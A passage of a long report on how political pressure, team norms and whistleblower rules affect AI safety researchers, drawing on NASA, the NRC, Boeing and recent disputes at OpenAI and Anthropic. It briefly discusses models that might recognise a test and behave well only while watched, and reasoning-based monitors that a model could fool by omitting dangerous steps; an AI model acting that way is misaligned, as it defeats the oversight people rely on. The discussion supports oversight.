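Lin, whom MeriTalk quotes, gave several reasons for doubting the security argument. Anthropic had no back door into models installed in the government's national security systems. Days before the designation, Hegseth had proposed using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply its technology, which would have treated the company as essential to national security. The government had also kept discussing a possible collaboration on Mythos. Lin concluded that officials had wanted to make an example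 of Anthropic for its "arrogance" in criticising them.

The government planned to appeal the ruling, according to *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic had a second lawsuit pending in Washington over a separate designation that could exclude it from civilian government contracts.

Lin's findings are strong evidence that officials retaliated against Anthropic, but much weaker evidence of how the dispute affected its researchers. Earlier in the case, she said the government was trying to "chill public debate" over the military use of AI, but such an attempt may fail. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published his call for a slower pace of AI development 16 days after the ruling, so the dispute had not silenced him. A researcher with less power might have reacted differently. Someone measuring how often Claude misidentifies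 people in drone footage, for example, would know that her results could become evidence in a dispute worth billions. That could make her more careful, or it could persuade her to study something else.

Kempner's results suggest that winning in court may not undo the damage. The NIH researchers also won, in that they kept all their grants, but many still changed their work. However, they had to go back to the same agency for money, whereas Anthropic's researchers don't apply to the Pentagon for their salaries and had an employer that was willing to fight.

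### The "woke AI" order and the government institutes

Trump's executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, uses the government's power as a customer in a less confrontational way. It directs agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. "Truth-seeking" includes being accurate and admitting uncertainty, and "ideological neutrality" means that developers should not build partisan judgements into a model's answers. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideology that can distort those answers.

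The order covers what agencies buy, so a developer can still study whatever it likes. It would affect research because companies want to sell to the government. Some safety work fits the order well, since a test for false answers measures truth-seeking. Tests for discrimination are more open to political objection. If a researcher finds that a medical chatbot gives worse advice to black patients, an official could treat the finding as evidence of a factual error that the company should fix, or as an attempt to impose diversity policy. A cautious manager may avoid that risk by giving the researcher another project.

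Governments also changed the public institutes that test advanced models. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would concentrate on serious dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, rather than on bias or freedom of speech. In June the US Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The centre would still evaluate risks to national security, but it would also assess foreign AI systems and oppose what the department considered burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

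A developer whose safety team works with these institutes has a reason to study what they study. That would favour research on weapons and hacking over research on discrimination, and could bring more attention to the catastrophic risks that worry many safety researchers. The changes are therefore better evidence of new priorities than of a general retreat from safety. An institute's name is also weak evidence of the work it does, so measuring the effect would require comparing the tests each institute ran before and after the change.

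### Pressure on OpenAI from House Democrats

Politicians also press companies to take more care. On 29 October 2026, twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to OpenAI about the three safety researchers it had dismissed. They asked Sam Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers for sharing safety information, and to keep OpenAI's pause on its most capable models until there was independent oversight. They also asked what the researchers had shared and with whom, why this was a reason to dismiss them, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the letter.

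In their letter, the lawmakers called the three "apparent whistleblowers" who had shared information with an outside safety group. That description goes further than the public evidence supports, although the lawmakers also noted OpenAI's side of the dispute.

In the letter, the lawmakers also cite a New York Times report that, months before the attack on Hugging Face, two employees told OpenAI's executives the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time. The lawmakers complained that OpenAI had not mentioned the warnings in its August reply to a previous letter from Casar.

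This kind of attention could make researchers more candid. An executive who expects Congress to ask about the next dismissal has a reason to make sure it is fair, and employees who know this may feel safer speaking up. But all twenty signatories were Democrats, who were then in the minority in the House and could not force OpenAI to answer. If monitorability comes to look like a Democratic cause, Republican officials, and colleagues who have to work with them, may take a researcher who defends it less seriously. Spenkuch and colleagues found that Democratic and Republican officers reacted about equally to a president from the other party. A safety team probably includes supporters of both parties, so it could lose some goodwill among its own members by allying with either one.

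The request to extend the pause could affect research more directly. According to the letter, OpenAI had paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. A longer pause would give safety researchers more time to work on safeguards, but it might also keep them from experimenting on the models that worry them most. Lawmakers who want both caution and research would need to say which tests should continue.

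### Where direction becomes interference

Elected officials have a good claim to influence what safety researchers study. The public would suffer in an AI disaster, and voters can remove a president or a member of Congress but not the head of a safety team. Researchers have their own political views and career interests, and the risks they find most interesting may not be the ones that matter most to everyone else. A government that wants more work on cyberattacks and less on offensive language is making a legitimate political choice. A version of this argument supported the Pentagon's position, since few people would want a software supplier to decide which wars a country may fight.

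American presidents have made a similar case against their own civil service. In 2020 Donald Trump issued an order creating a job category called Schedule F. By some estimates, it would have let him dismiss up to 50,000 officials at will, compared with about 4,000 in political posts. Supporters said that job protection let civil servants pursue their own policies. Joe Biden revoked the order before it took full effect. Potter found that civil servants have discretion and use it, but that researchers disagree about whether this systematically works against presidents.

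Potter found clearer evidence that job protection has benefits. A meta-analysis of 96 studies covering more than 150 countries linked merit-based hiring, merit-based promotion and secure jobs to better government performance and less corruption. She also cites a study of Brazil under President Bolsonaro, in which career officials said less qualified political appointees had led them to keep quiet, out of fear or because they had given up. Political leaders can therefore have the right to set priorities and still lose useful information because of how they enforce them.

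Political direction becomes interference when officials try to decide a study's answer as well as its question. A minister may ask a safety team to spend a year studying whether a model can hack. But if she then has the team leave out the tasks on which the model succeeded, the team's report will be false, even if her policy is popular. One test is whether the official would accept the opposite result.

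Some NIH employees say that officials have moved from cancelling grants to screening the wording of grants with an algorithm and making researchers renegotiate it. Jenna Norton, an NIH programme officer speaking for herself, said that officials sometimes ask for absurd changes, such as a different outcome three years into a study. The NIH did not comment on this claim. The account, in R&D World's *NIH employees warn of ‘institutionalized destruction’* (2026), comes from people who are campaigning against the policy.

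Choosing an outcome measure before a study begins is part of setting priorities, but changing it later is dangerous because somebody may already know which result looks best. If a model has no real problem and a team runs ten independent tests, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. An official who could pick the measure afterwards could therefore often report a danger that wasn't there. She could hide a real danger even more easily, by picking a measure that had missed it.

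By this standard, the changes to the two institutes' remits are direction. So is the woke AI order, as long as officials judge a model by its answers and don't penalise a company for publishing evidence of discrimination. The Democrats' letter is ordinary oversight, though it would have been interference if they had demanded that OpenAI's researchers declare a model unsafe. The action against Anthropic was interference, even though nobody is known to have asked its researchers to alter a result. Officials imposed a penalty that Lin found was a response to criticism, and people who expect to be penalised for criticism may withhold a finding without being asked.

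Self-censorship is similarly hard to classify, because all researchers adapt to their funders. Kempner uses the word only for silence that people attribute to a political controversy, and excludes the routine tailoring of proposals to a funder's priorities. At an AI company, the two would be hard to separate. A researcher who drops a study of military uses may be afraid of the Pentagon, or may have learned that her manager wants something else this year.

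### Changes in company policy and changes in research

In February 2026 Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it intends to have in place as its models become more dangerous, and gave the political climate as one reason. It described that climate as hostile to regulation, with governments putting competitiveness and economic growth first and safety making little progress in Washington. It also cited scientific uncertainty about the risks, and requirements too strict for any company to meet easily on its own. The new policy separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do.

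This is unusually direct evidence that politics affected a developer's safety policy, because the company said so itself. Its account may still be self-serving, since Anthropic had commercial reasons to want more freedom, and blaming a hostile government makes it look better than blaming competition. The Pentagon's designation came in the same month, but that doesn't show that either event caused the other.

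A change in a company's commitments may or may not change what its safety team does. Researchers could run the same tests under the new policy but have less influence, because managers would be less obliged to act on the results. Or the team could gain work, if managers wanted better evidence because fewer decisions followed automatically from a rule.

None of the AI cases described here shows that a safety team dropped a project, changed its methods or altered a finding because of political pressure. The Pentagon dispute concerned contracts and the company's speech, the executive order concerned purchasing, and the Responsible Scaling Policy is a set of commitments by management. Such changes could still have happened, and they would be easy to miss from outside. The NIH's decisions in 2004 left every grant in place, for example, and Kempner learned about the abandoned studies by asking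 the researchers. Someone could ask Anthropic's safety staff her questions, as well as whether they had planned any work on surveillance or autonomous weapons before February 2026 and what became of it.

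## Which team norms protect safety work when people disagree?

Researchers who expect a penalty for reporting bad news can drop a project or keep quiet without anyone telling them to. A team can change part of that expectation through its norms, which are shared understandings of how members treat each other. Some norms are informal, such as thanking a colleague who finds a mistake. Others are written procedures, and the best-known come from nuclear power, spaceflight and aviation.

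### Psychological safety

A leader builds psychological safety mostly through small, repeated acts. Before giving her opinion, she asks what she has missed. She admits her errors and responds to bad news by asking about the evidence. An evaluator who has seen a colleague raise a false alarm without losing anyone's respect will be more willing to mention three odd transcripts.

*Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (Edmondson, 1999), the standard study, covered 51 teams in a manufacturing company. Teams with more psychological safety did more of what Edmondson called learning behaviour, such as asking for feedback and discussing errors. Confidence in the team's ability made no further difference once she accounted for psychological safety. She also found that learning behaviour explained the link between psychological safety and performance, so a team that felt safe but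 never examined its mistakes would gain little from that safety.

Members of a psychologically safe team can tell each other that an analysis is wrong. Psychological safety is easy to confuse with friendliness. According to the website Psych Safety's summary of her paper, Edmondson distinguished it from permissiveness and from cohesiveness, which can suppress disagreement.

*Psychological Safety: A Meta-Analytic Review and Extension* (Frazier et al., 2017) combined 136 samples with more than 22,000 people and nearly 5,000 groups. Psychological safety was associated with more information sharing, more learning behaviour and better performance. This makes it very unlikely that Edmondson's result was peculiar to one factory. But most of the underlying studies were surveys, so they have the same weakness as the research on team conflict: success may make people feel safe. Eldor, Hodor and Cappelli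 (2023) found that very high levels of psychological safety were associated with worse performance on routine tasks, which could matter for a team that runs the same tests on every new model.

Software teams resemble AI safety teams more than factory workers do. *Psychological Safety in Software Engineering Teams* (Manzoor, Akbar and colleagues, 2026) mapped 112 studies published between 2006 and June 2026. Researchers linked psychological safety to productivity in 67 of them, but to software quality in only 25. Quality is the more relevant outcome for a safety team because it depends on people noticing and reporting faults.

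Manzoor and colleagues criticise this literature mainly because researchers define and measure psychological safety in so many ways that their results are hard to combine, and because they have little evidence about which practices increase it or how long any improvement lasts. Only 44 of the studies discussed ways of improving it. The reported barriers include silence, blame, hierarchy, unclear roles and heavy workloads, but the number of studies that mention a barrier doesn't show how much harm it does.

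The mapping study has its own problems. Its search included papers on "human factors" or "social factors" even if they did not mention psychological safety, and its quality check excluded none of the 112 studies. Manzoor and colleagues also count 63 studies on barriers in one place and 89 in another. But their conclusion that the evidence on interventions is thin doesn't depend on the exact count. Managers have good reason to want a psychologically safe team, but much less evidence on how to create one.

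### Asking for dissent

Some managers try to make disagreement safer by assigning one member to play devil's advocate and argue against the group's preferred decision. Because the role is official, her colleagues shouldn't hold her dissent against her, and the group hears an objection it might otherwise have missed.

*Devil's Advocate Versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared groups that included a person who sincerely held a minority view with groups that included a devil's advocate. The study tested three versions of the devil's advocate, which differed in what the group knew about the advocate's own opinion. Groups with a sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions than groups with any kind of devil's advocate.

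One explanation is that people respond differently to an objection when they know the speaker was assigned to make it, because they can answer it without wondering why an intelligent colleague believes it. A related experiment by Nemeth's group suggested that a devil's advocate also leads people to think of more reasons for their original view, which could leave a team more confident but no better informed.

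Assigned criticism can still help. In a 1990 meta-analysis of laboratory experiments, Charles Schwenk found that people made better decisions with a devil's advocate than with only an expert's recommendation. Taken together, the experiments favour a sincere critic over an assigned one, and an assigned critic over none. They mostly used short tasks and people with no career at stake, so they can't show what happens when the dissenter's manager wants to launch a product.

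*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) draws lessons for AI from earlier technological disasters. It describes how organisations that build dangerous systems have used "curmudgeons", people whose job is to question safety claims and trace plausible routes to failure. One method is the assurance case, a structured argument in which a company makes a specific safety claim and lists the evidence for it. Someone other than its author then has to challenge each step. Kroll and colleagues warn that a critic who lacks independence, information, protection from retaliation or influence over the decision may only give the appearance of scrutiny.

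A manager can also look for doubts that people already have by running a premortem, in which the team imagines that its project has failed and each member writes down why. Since everyone starts by assuming failure, nobody has to be the first to predict it. A safety team could imagine that, six months after release, criminals are using the new model to hack hospitals. If four of eight members independently blame the same untested safeguard, the manager has found sincere dissent that she can follow up.

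### Formal dissent at a nuclear regulator and NASA

An informal objection can disappear when a meeting ends. Formal dissent procedures require somebody with authority to answer it and keep the answer.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear plants, lets its employees file a differing professional opinion against an established technical position. The employee normally discusses the disagreement with her managers first. If that fails, the procedure works as follows:

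1. She submits a written statement of the agency's position, her own view, and the consequences if the agency doesn't change course.
2. A programme manager checks that the issue qualifies. If it does, a senior manager appoints a small panel to review it, and the employee can propose candidates for one of the seats.
3. The panel interviews her, examines the evidence and reports its conclusions to the senior manager.
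4. That manager makes a decision and explains it to her in writing.
5. She can appeal to the agency's top executive or, in some cases, to the commissioners.

Under a separate procedure for draft documents, an employee can decline to sign and attach her reasons, so the approver sees the objection before deciding.

In 2013 Michael Peck, formerly the NRC's senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, filed a differing professional opinion. He argued that new information about nearby earthquake faults put the plant outside the terms of its licence, and that it should shut down until the owner could show it was safe. The panel disagreed, and the agency's executive director rejected his appeal in September 2014, but Peck got a technical answer and outsiders could later read both sides.

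The NRC receives only a handful of these opinions in most years. Managers could be settling most disputes early, or employees could be afraid to file, so the low number is weak evidence of how well the system works. The agency bans retaliation against people who use the system, but in a 2018 internal study, some staff who had raised differing views said it had hurt their careers. Their accounts don't establish how often managers retaliated. A stronger test would compare the dissenters' appraisals and promotions, before and after they filed, with those of similar colleagues.

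NASA rebuilt its procedures after the space shuttle Columbia broke up in February 2003, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had struck the wing during launch. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers wanted images of the damage, but managers did not pursue them. One engineer, Rodney Rocha, wrote an email protesting the decision but never sent it to those managers.

The accident investigators recommended an independent technical authority, a group that would control technical requirements and any exceptions to them. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. NASA's present version separates the people who manage a project from the people who judge its engineering, safety and medical risks. An engineer who objects can therefore go to someone whose success doesn't depend on the launch date.

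NASA also gives people who disagree with a decision a clear choice between supporting it anyway and filing a formal dissent. In a formal dissent, the two sides write a joint statement of the facts they agree on, their positions and reasons, and what each recommends. The statement goes to the next level of management, which has to decide. The dissenter can appeal as far as the head of NASA, and the project keeps a record of the dissent. Writing down the facts together is useful because it shows whether the dispute is about the evidence or about how much risk to accept.

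The 2006 flight of the shuttle Discovery shows how such a system can handle dissent at the top. NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its chief safety officer, Bryan O'Connor, both recommended against launching because foam might come off part of the fuel tank. The agency's head, Michael Griffin, overruled them. He reasoned that the crew could shelter in the space station if foam damaged the shuttle, so the main risk was to the vehicle and the programme. Scolese and O'Connor recorded their objections but did not appeal, and Discovery returned safely.

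A risky decision can turn out well, so the safe landing doesn't prove that Griffin was right. The dissenters' later careers are more informative. Scolese became NASA's acting head, and O'Connor kept his post for several more years. But both were senior officials whose job was to object. A survey NASA commissioned in 2004, while its reforms were still under way, found that employees did not yet feel fully comfortable raising safety concerns with management.

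### Blameless review

In a blameless review after an incident, managers ask why each person's actions made sense to that person at the time, and what allowed those actions to do harm. The team reconstructs a timeline, lists the conditions that contributed, and gives each correction an owner and a deadline. The report identifies people by role, such as "the engineer on duty", instead of by name. The reasoning is that people who expect punishment will hide details that others need to prevent the next incident.

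Kroll and colleagues point out that software companies already hold blameless reviews and rehearse disasters as part of site reliability engineering, the discipline that keeps large internet services running. In an informal study, Google staff who had previously worked in safety-critical industries named a similar review culture as one of four habits those industries shared. This evidence supports the idea that software engineers can adopt the practice, but it consists of opinions from practitioners who already believed in blameless reviews, and it doesn't measure how many incidents they prevented.

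Teams that use blameless review can still discipline some conduct. Many hospitals and airlines console staff who make an honest slip, coach those who take a risky shortcut, and discipline those whose misconduct is reckless or deliberate. American pilots can avoid a penalty for an accidental violation by promptly reporting it to a confidential system that NASA runs, but this doesn't cover crimes or deliberate violations. In 2009 the doctors Robert Wachter and Peter Pronovost argued that hospitals should also penalise staff who repeatedly ignore basic rules, such as washing their hands.

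The difficult part is deciding which category an incident belongs to, as in the dispute over Jasmine Wang's dismissal from OpenAI. If the people who investigate an incident also decide whether it was an honest mistake, employees have to trust them before they can trust a promise to forgive honest mistakes. One remedy is for someone outside the management chain to decide, using categories the company has already published.

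### The authority to stop work

Stop-work authority lets any worker halt a task she believes is dangerous. She tells people to stop, makes the situation safe and reports what she saw. Her supervisor and the relevant experts then investigate, and work resumes only when a designated person has cleared it. Under this rule, whoever wants to continue has to show that the work is safe. By contrast, the night before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, engineers who opposed launching in the cold had to prove that it was unsafe.

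The authority to stop work has little value if nobody uses it. Workers on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig had this authority in April 2010. On the day of the disaster, the crew should have realised from a pressure test that the well was not sealed. They accepted a harmless explanation for the readings and carried on, and the explosion killed 11 people. Fear may have played a part, but people also have to recognise a danger before they can stop work because of it. The crew's mistake resembles the anchoring that rudeness makes worse.

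When a team agrees on a stop rule in advance, stopping depends less on one person's nerve. Reliability engineers use an error budget, the amount of failure a service may have in a given period. If a service is meant to work 99.9 per cent of the time, its budget for a 30-day month is 0.001 × 30 × 24 × 60, or about 43 minutes. Once failures use up those minutes, the team stops launching new features and works on reliability. Executives can usually override the rule, but doing so is deliberately difficult and requires a review afterwards.

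Kroll and colleagues doubt that an error budget takes the politics out of launches. They argue that the political decision just happens earlier, when leaders commit to a limit. They also note that uptime serves a company's own interests and that reliability engineers accept some failures. An AI developer can't accept a set number of escaped AI agents each month. But it could still commit in advance, by writing down before a test which result will stop a release and who may overrule that decision.

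Letting one person stop work can cause long delays. If each stop lasted two days and only one in 20 uncovered a real danger, a company would lose 40 days for every danger it caught. That delay would be worthwhile to catch a model that helps people build weapons, but not one that gives bad restaurant advice. To reduce delays, a company could limit the authority to particular tests, or let one person stop work only briefly before others have to agree.

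### Formal protection and continued pressure at Boeing

Pressure on Boeing's safety staff continued despite formal protections. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises some Boeing employees to check on its behalf that the company's aircraft meet the rules. They are supposed to exercise independent judgement, but Boeing pays them. Safety researchers at AI developers are in a similar position, though without a regulator's authority behind them.

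Two 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both crashes involved a new flight-control system that could push the nose down. Kroll and colleagues write that commercial pressure led Boeing to suppress many of the safety activities for this system. Boeing told regulators that the system had worked well on a military tanker, but it worked differently on the MAX. Boeing did not tell pilots about key differences.

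In 2016, while Boeing was seeking approval for the MAX, it ran a survey whose results a congressional investigation later published. Of the authorised employees who replied, 39 per cent perceived undue pressure and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. Two years before the first crash, Boeing therefore had a warning from the employees who were supposed to protect safety.

Congress passed a law in 2020 that strengthened protection against interference with these employees and required a review by an expert panel. The panel reported in February 2024, after examining more than 4,000 pages of documents and interviewing over 250 people. It found that Boeing had reorganised the management of the authorised employees, which reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation. But managers could still retaliate through pay and the rankings that determined whom the company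 would lay off first. Some interviewees doubted that Boeing's reporting systems would protect them from retaliation. The panel also found a disconnect between senior managers and other staff over safety culture.

The panel's finding on pay is the most practical one for an AI developer. The panel did not measure how often managers punished anyone, however, and fear can outlast the conduct that caused it. A company may forbid retaliation and open a confidential hotline, but an evaluator will also notice who writes her appraisal. If the executive whose launch she delayed has a say in her bonus, those measures may not protect her pay.

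### Robinson's comparison with nuclear plants and airports

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, thinks that AI developers lack the habits of these older industries. He worked at OpenAI for three and a half years, helped draft its *Preparedness Framework* and oversaw the reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to The Indian Express. The Atlantic published his essay "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken" on 3 October 2026. He argued that a fast-paced culture makes failures more likely, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026).

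Robinson criticized iterative deployment, OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards as problems emerge. He thought this had served the company well when failures were small, but that the consequences of failure were growing with the models' abilities. He blamed the culture rather than individuals, because it begins with optimism about solving each problem as it arises. His former colleagues "are smart, work hard, and try to make good choices", he wrote, in a passage quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026).

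Robinson writes that nuclear plants and busy airports have "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" so that one person's inevitable mistake doesn't lead to disaster. Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* summarises this part of the essay. Suppose a dangerous model has a 10 per cent chance of getting past each of three checks. If the checks fail independently, its chance of passing all three is 0.1³, or 1 in 1,000. If all three rely on reading the model's written reasoning, and the model leaves out the dangerous part, the chance could be close to 1 in 10. Redundancy therefore requires different kinds of checks, and Robinson's comparison is most useful as a reason to ask how much a company's safeguards have in common.

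In remarks quoted by Mint, Robinson wanted AI companies to rely more on safety experts from other fields. He also wanted them to develop the science to ensure that models behave safely when nobody is watching, before they build much more capable systems. This second request shows the limits of the comparison with nuclear engineering. Nuclear engineers know a great deal about how a reactor can fail, but no one can yet give a comparable list for a model that might recognise a test and behave well only until it is over.

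Defenders of iterative deployment could also reply that aviation became safe partly through trial and error. Investigators studied crashes, airlines changed their procedures, and people in the industry say its checklists "are written in blood". The reply works for accidents that a society can survive and learn from. Robinson argues that a major loss of control over AI might not be one of them, so how far a company should rely on trial and error depends on how bad it thinks the worst failure could be.

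OpenAI replied that it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could "safely manage and secure", and that it paused training or held models back when necessary. It also said it was expanding its work with outside evaluators and its real-time monitoring of models. But several of its pauses followed incidents, which is the pattern Robinson was criticising. A launch that OpenAI delayed because a planned check had failed, before anything went wrong outside the company, would be better evidence against him.

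Kroll and colleagues share Robinson's interest in older industries but would object to some of his reasoning. They reject the idea that AI itself is a coming catastrophe, and look for risk in the organisations that build and use it. Following the sociologist Susan Silbey, they also warn against treating safety culture as something a company can install. A culture grows out of a workplace's history and its distribution of power. If a developer copied NASA's dissent form but still rewarded managers only for launches, few people would probably use the form.

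Documents can also become rituals that people complete after making the decision. Silicon Valley Bank's risk staff ran a stress test that showed how badly a rise in interest rates would hurt the bank. No rule prevented people from changing the model's assumptions when they disliked the result, and the bank changed them. It collapsed about two and a half years later, after interest rates rose.

Kroll and colleagues chose their historical cases from organisations that had suffered disasters. Many companies with rushed schedules and timid employees have never had a disaster, so the cases can't show how much those traits raise the risk. They are better at showing how a particular safeguard can fail, such as a warning that reached managers but could not stop a launch. Kroll and colleagues emphasise whether an organisation has agreed beforehand to treat a concern as decisive.

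### One dispute from first objection to recorded decision

An invented case shows how the norms might work together. A developer uses 200 tasks to test whether a new model can break into computer networks. The developer had agreed beforehand that an independent technical authority would have to approve the release if the model completed 5 per cent or more of the tasks. The day before the launch, the model completes nine, or 4.5 per cent.

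Hana, an evaluator, notices that 40 tasks ended early because the test server ran out of time, and that the scoring software counted them as failures. She doesn't yet know whether this matters, but when her team leader, Ruth, opens the meeting by asking what might be wrong with the result, Hana raises it. She says the score isn't reliable because 40 tasks never finished, and doesn't mention that Marcus wrote the software.

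Marcus disagrees. He says the unfinished tasks were the longest and hardest, so the model would probably have failed them anyway. Because he sincerely disagrees, Ruth doesn't need to appoint a devil's advocate. She asks both of them what evidence would change their minds, much as the participants in the adversarial collaboration on AI risk looked for their cruxes. They agree to run the 40 tasks again with more time.

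One more success would bring the total to the limit of ten. Even if the model had only a 2 per cent chance of completing each of the 40 unfinished tasks, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55 per cent. Marcus is therefore wrong to ignore these tasks, even if he is right about how hard they are.

The new run will take two days. The company lets any evaluator who names the missing evidence hold a release for up to three days, and only the technical authority can end the hold early. Hana places a hold. The product executive is annoyed, but she doesn't have to persuade him. The results arrive on the second day, and the model has completed two more tasks.

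| Treatment of the 40 unfinished tasks | Tasks completed | Share | Reaches the 5% limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 9 of 200 | 4.5% | No |
| Leave them out | 9 of 160 | 5.6% | Yes |
| Run them again with more time | 11 of 200 | 5.5% | Yes |

Marcus accepts the new total but now objects that, with only 200 tasks, the model's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 10 per cent, so one task over the limit proves very little. Hana agrees with his statistics but replies that the same range includes rates well above 5 per cent, and that the company set the limit for the observed score because it knew the test would be imprecise. If people could reopen the limit after every unwelcome result, it would not restrain anyone.

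The product executive wants to release the model to everyone with extra monitoring. Hana wants to wait until outside testers have attacked the safeguards. Following NASA's example, they write one statement together. It lists the facts they agree on, including the 11 completed tasks and the margin of error, then gives each person's recommendation and reasons. Both sign it, and it goes to the technical authority, who has no responsibility for the launch date or the product's revenue.

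She refuses a general release but allows 50 business customers to use the model with its hacking safeguards switched on. Hana still disagrees, because nobody has tested those safeguards against a determined attacker. She appeals to the chief executive, who hears her the same afternoon and upholds the decision. Hana loses the argument, as Peck did at the NRC, but she gets an answer from someone who could have changed the outcome.

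Ruth then leads a blameless review of the scoring error. The team finds that the software treated any unfinished task as a failure by default, and that no one had checked what would happen if the server timed out. Marcus fixes the default and rescores the last three models. He isn't punished, though he could have been if he had noticed the problem and hidden it. The company also takes a lesson from Boeing and excludes the product executive from decisions about Hana's pay and appraisal that year.

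The technical authority enters the decision in a permanent record that the board and outside evaluators can read. She includes her name, the date, the original and corrected scores, and her reasons for a limited release. Hana writes the paragraph on her own dissent, and nobody else may edit it. The entry ends with the condition for reopening the decision: if anyone gets the model to complete one of the 11 tasks with the safeguards on, the 50 customers lose access that day.

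## What protections do company policies and the law give researchers who speak up?

Norms like NASA's protect a dissenter only as long as her managers follow them. If a researcher doubts that her managers will, she needs a written promise from the company or, better, a right that a court can enforce.

### From exit agreements to written policies

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused with nearly $2 million at stake, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) recount in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. After the press reported the terms, OpenAI removed the clause from its standard paperwork and released most former employees from it.

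In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws were little help, because those laws protect people who report illegal acts and many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked AI companies to accept four principles:

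1. Don't use agreements, or threats to people's shares, to prevent criticism about risks.
2. Give current and former staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
3. Allow open criticism, provided it doesn't reveal trade secrets.
4. Don't punish people who publish confidential information about a risk after other routes have failed.

A month later, whistleblowers wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*, they said OpenAI's agreements could penalise staff for taking concerns to federal regulators and made staff give up their right to a whistleblower's reward.

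Companies have moved furthest on the first principle. In October 2024 Anthropic also promised not to use non-disparagement terms in ways that could discourage people from publicly raising safety concerns. On the second principle, OpenAI opened an anonymous Integrity Line in April 2024, shortly before its exit terms became public, and its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) followed in October.

There has been the least progress on the fourth principle. In a January statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that it still forbids current and former employees from revealing trade secrets, except in disclosures that the law protects, and gave national security as a reason. A former researcher can therefore say that a model is dangerous but may not be able to publish her evidence.

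### What the companies promise in writing

OpenAI was for some time the only one of the four companies with a public whistleblowing policy, according to AIWI, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI employees. Anthropic has since published part of its policy. Google DeepMind and Meta have not published a full policy, so their columns in the table are based on Google's and Meta's general codes of conduct.

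| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives a concern | Managers, the compliance team and others, who can pass it to a board committee | An emergency response system, a staff forum and a channel for breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy | Google's general reporting channels | Meta's general reporting channels |
| Anonymous reports | Yes | Yes, for suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy | At least for accounting concerns, as US law requires of listed companies | At least for accounting concerns, for the same reason |
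| Promise against retaliation | For any concern raised in good faith | For reports of suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy | General ban | General ban |
| Talking to outside evaluators | No specific rule, but unauthorised disclosure to third parties is misconduct | Staff should share information with METR, with exceptions | Unclear | Unclear |
| Is the full policy public? | Yes | In part | No | No |

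The current *Raising Concerns Policy*, which OpenAI (2026) revised in January, is the most detailed of these documents and also covers contractors. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report of misconduct within two working days and to give an update within 30 days. Between 30 and 45 days after some investigations, including those into retaliation, it may check whether the person who made the report has suffered for speaking up.

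Safety concerns at OpenAI go through a looser process. The compliance team and relevant experts ask whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. They can then take the matter to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's safety committee. OpenAI states that this is not a formal investigation and that some employees may remain dissatisfied. An evaluator who thinks a test is faulty could learn that the right people considered her objection but not why they rejected it, whereas the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission gives dissenters a written explanation.

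Anthropic had no public whistleblowing policy in November 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025). The policy it later published covers only suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. AIWI notes that the company has kept its policies on other misconduct private, but that evaluation organisations seem to be able to use the published policy's reporting channel.

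This narrow scope matters because Anthropic now has two sets of safety rules. In its Transparency Hub, an online summary of its commitments, Anthropic calls the Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and says it uses a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with California's law. A researcher who sees the company break the framework may have seen it break the law, which may not be true of a breach of the voluntary policy.

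Such promises are hard to enforce. AIWI points out that an internal policy creates no legal right unless it does so explicitly and the employment contract doesn't cancel it. Most American technology companies reserve the right to dismiss staff at will. So OpenAI promises to protect anyone who reports a concern to Congress, but an employee fired for doing so might have to rely on a law that gives her the same protection.

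AIWI also cites research by Kohn and colleagues in which people who had reported internally accounted for over 90 per cent of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. Most people report internally first, so they would make up most of the cases even if reporting internally were no riskier. For example, if 950 of 1,000 whistleblowers told only their company, 50 went straight to a regulator, and a tenth of each group suffered retaliation, the internal group would account for 95 of the 100 cases.

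### California's SB 53

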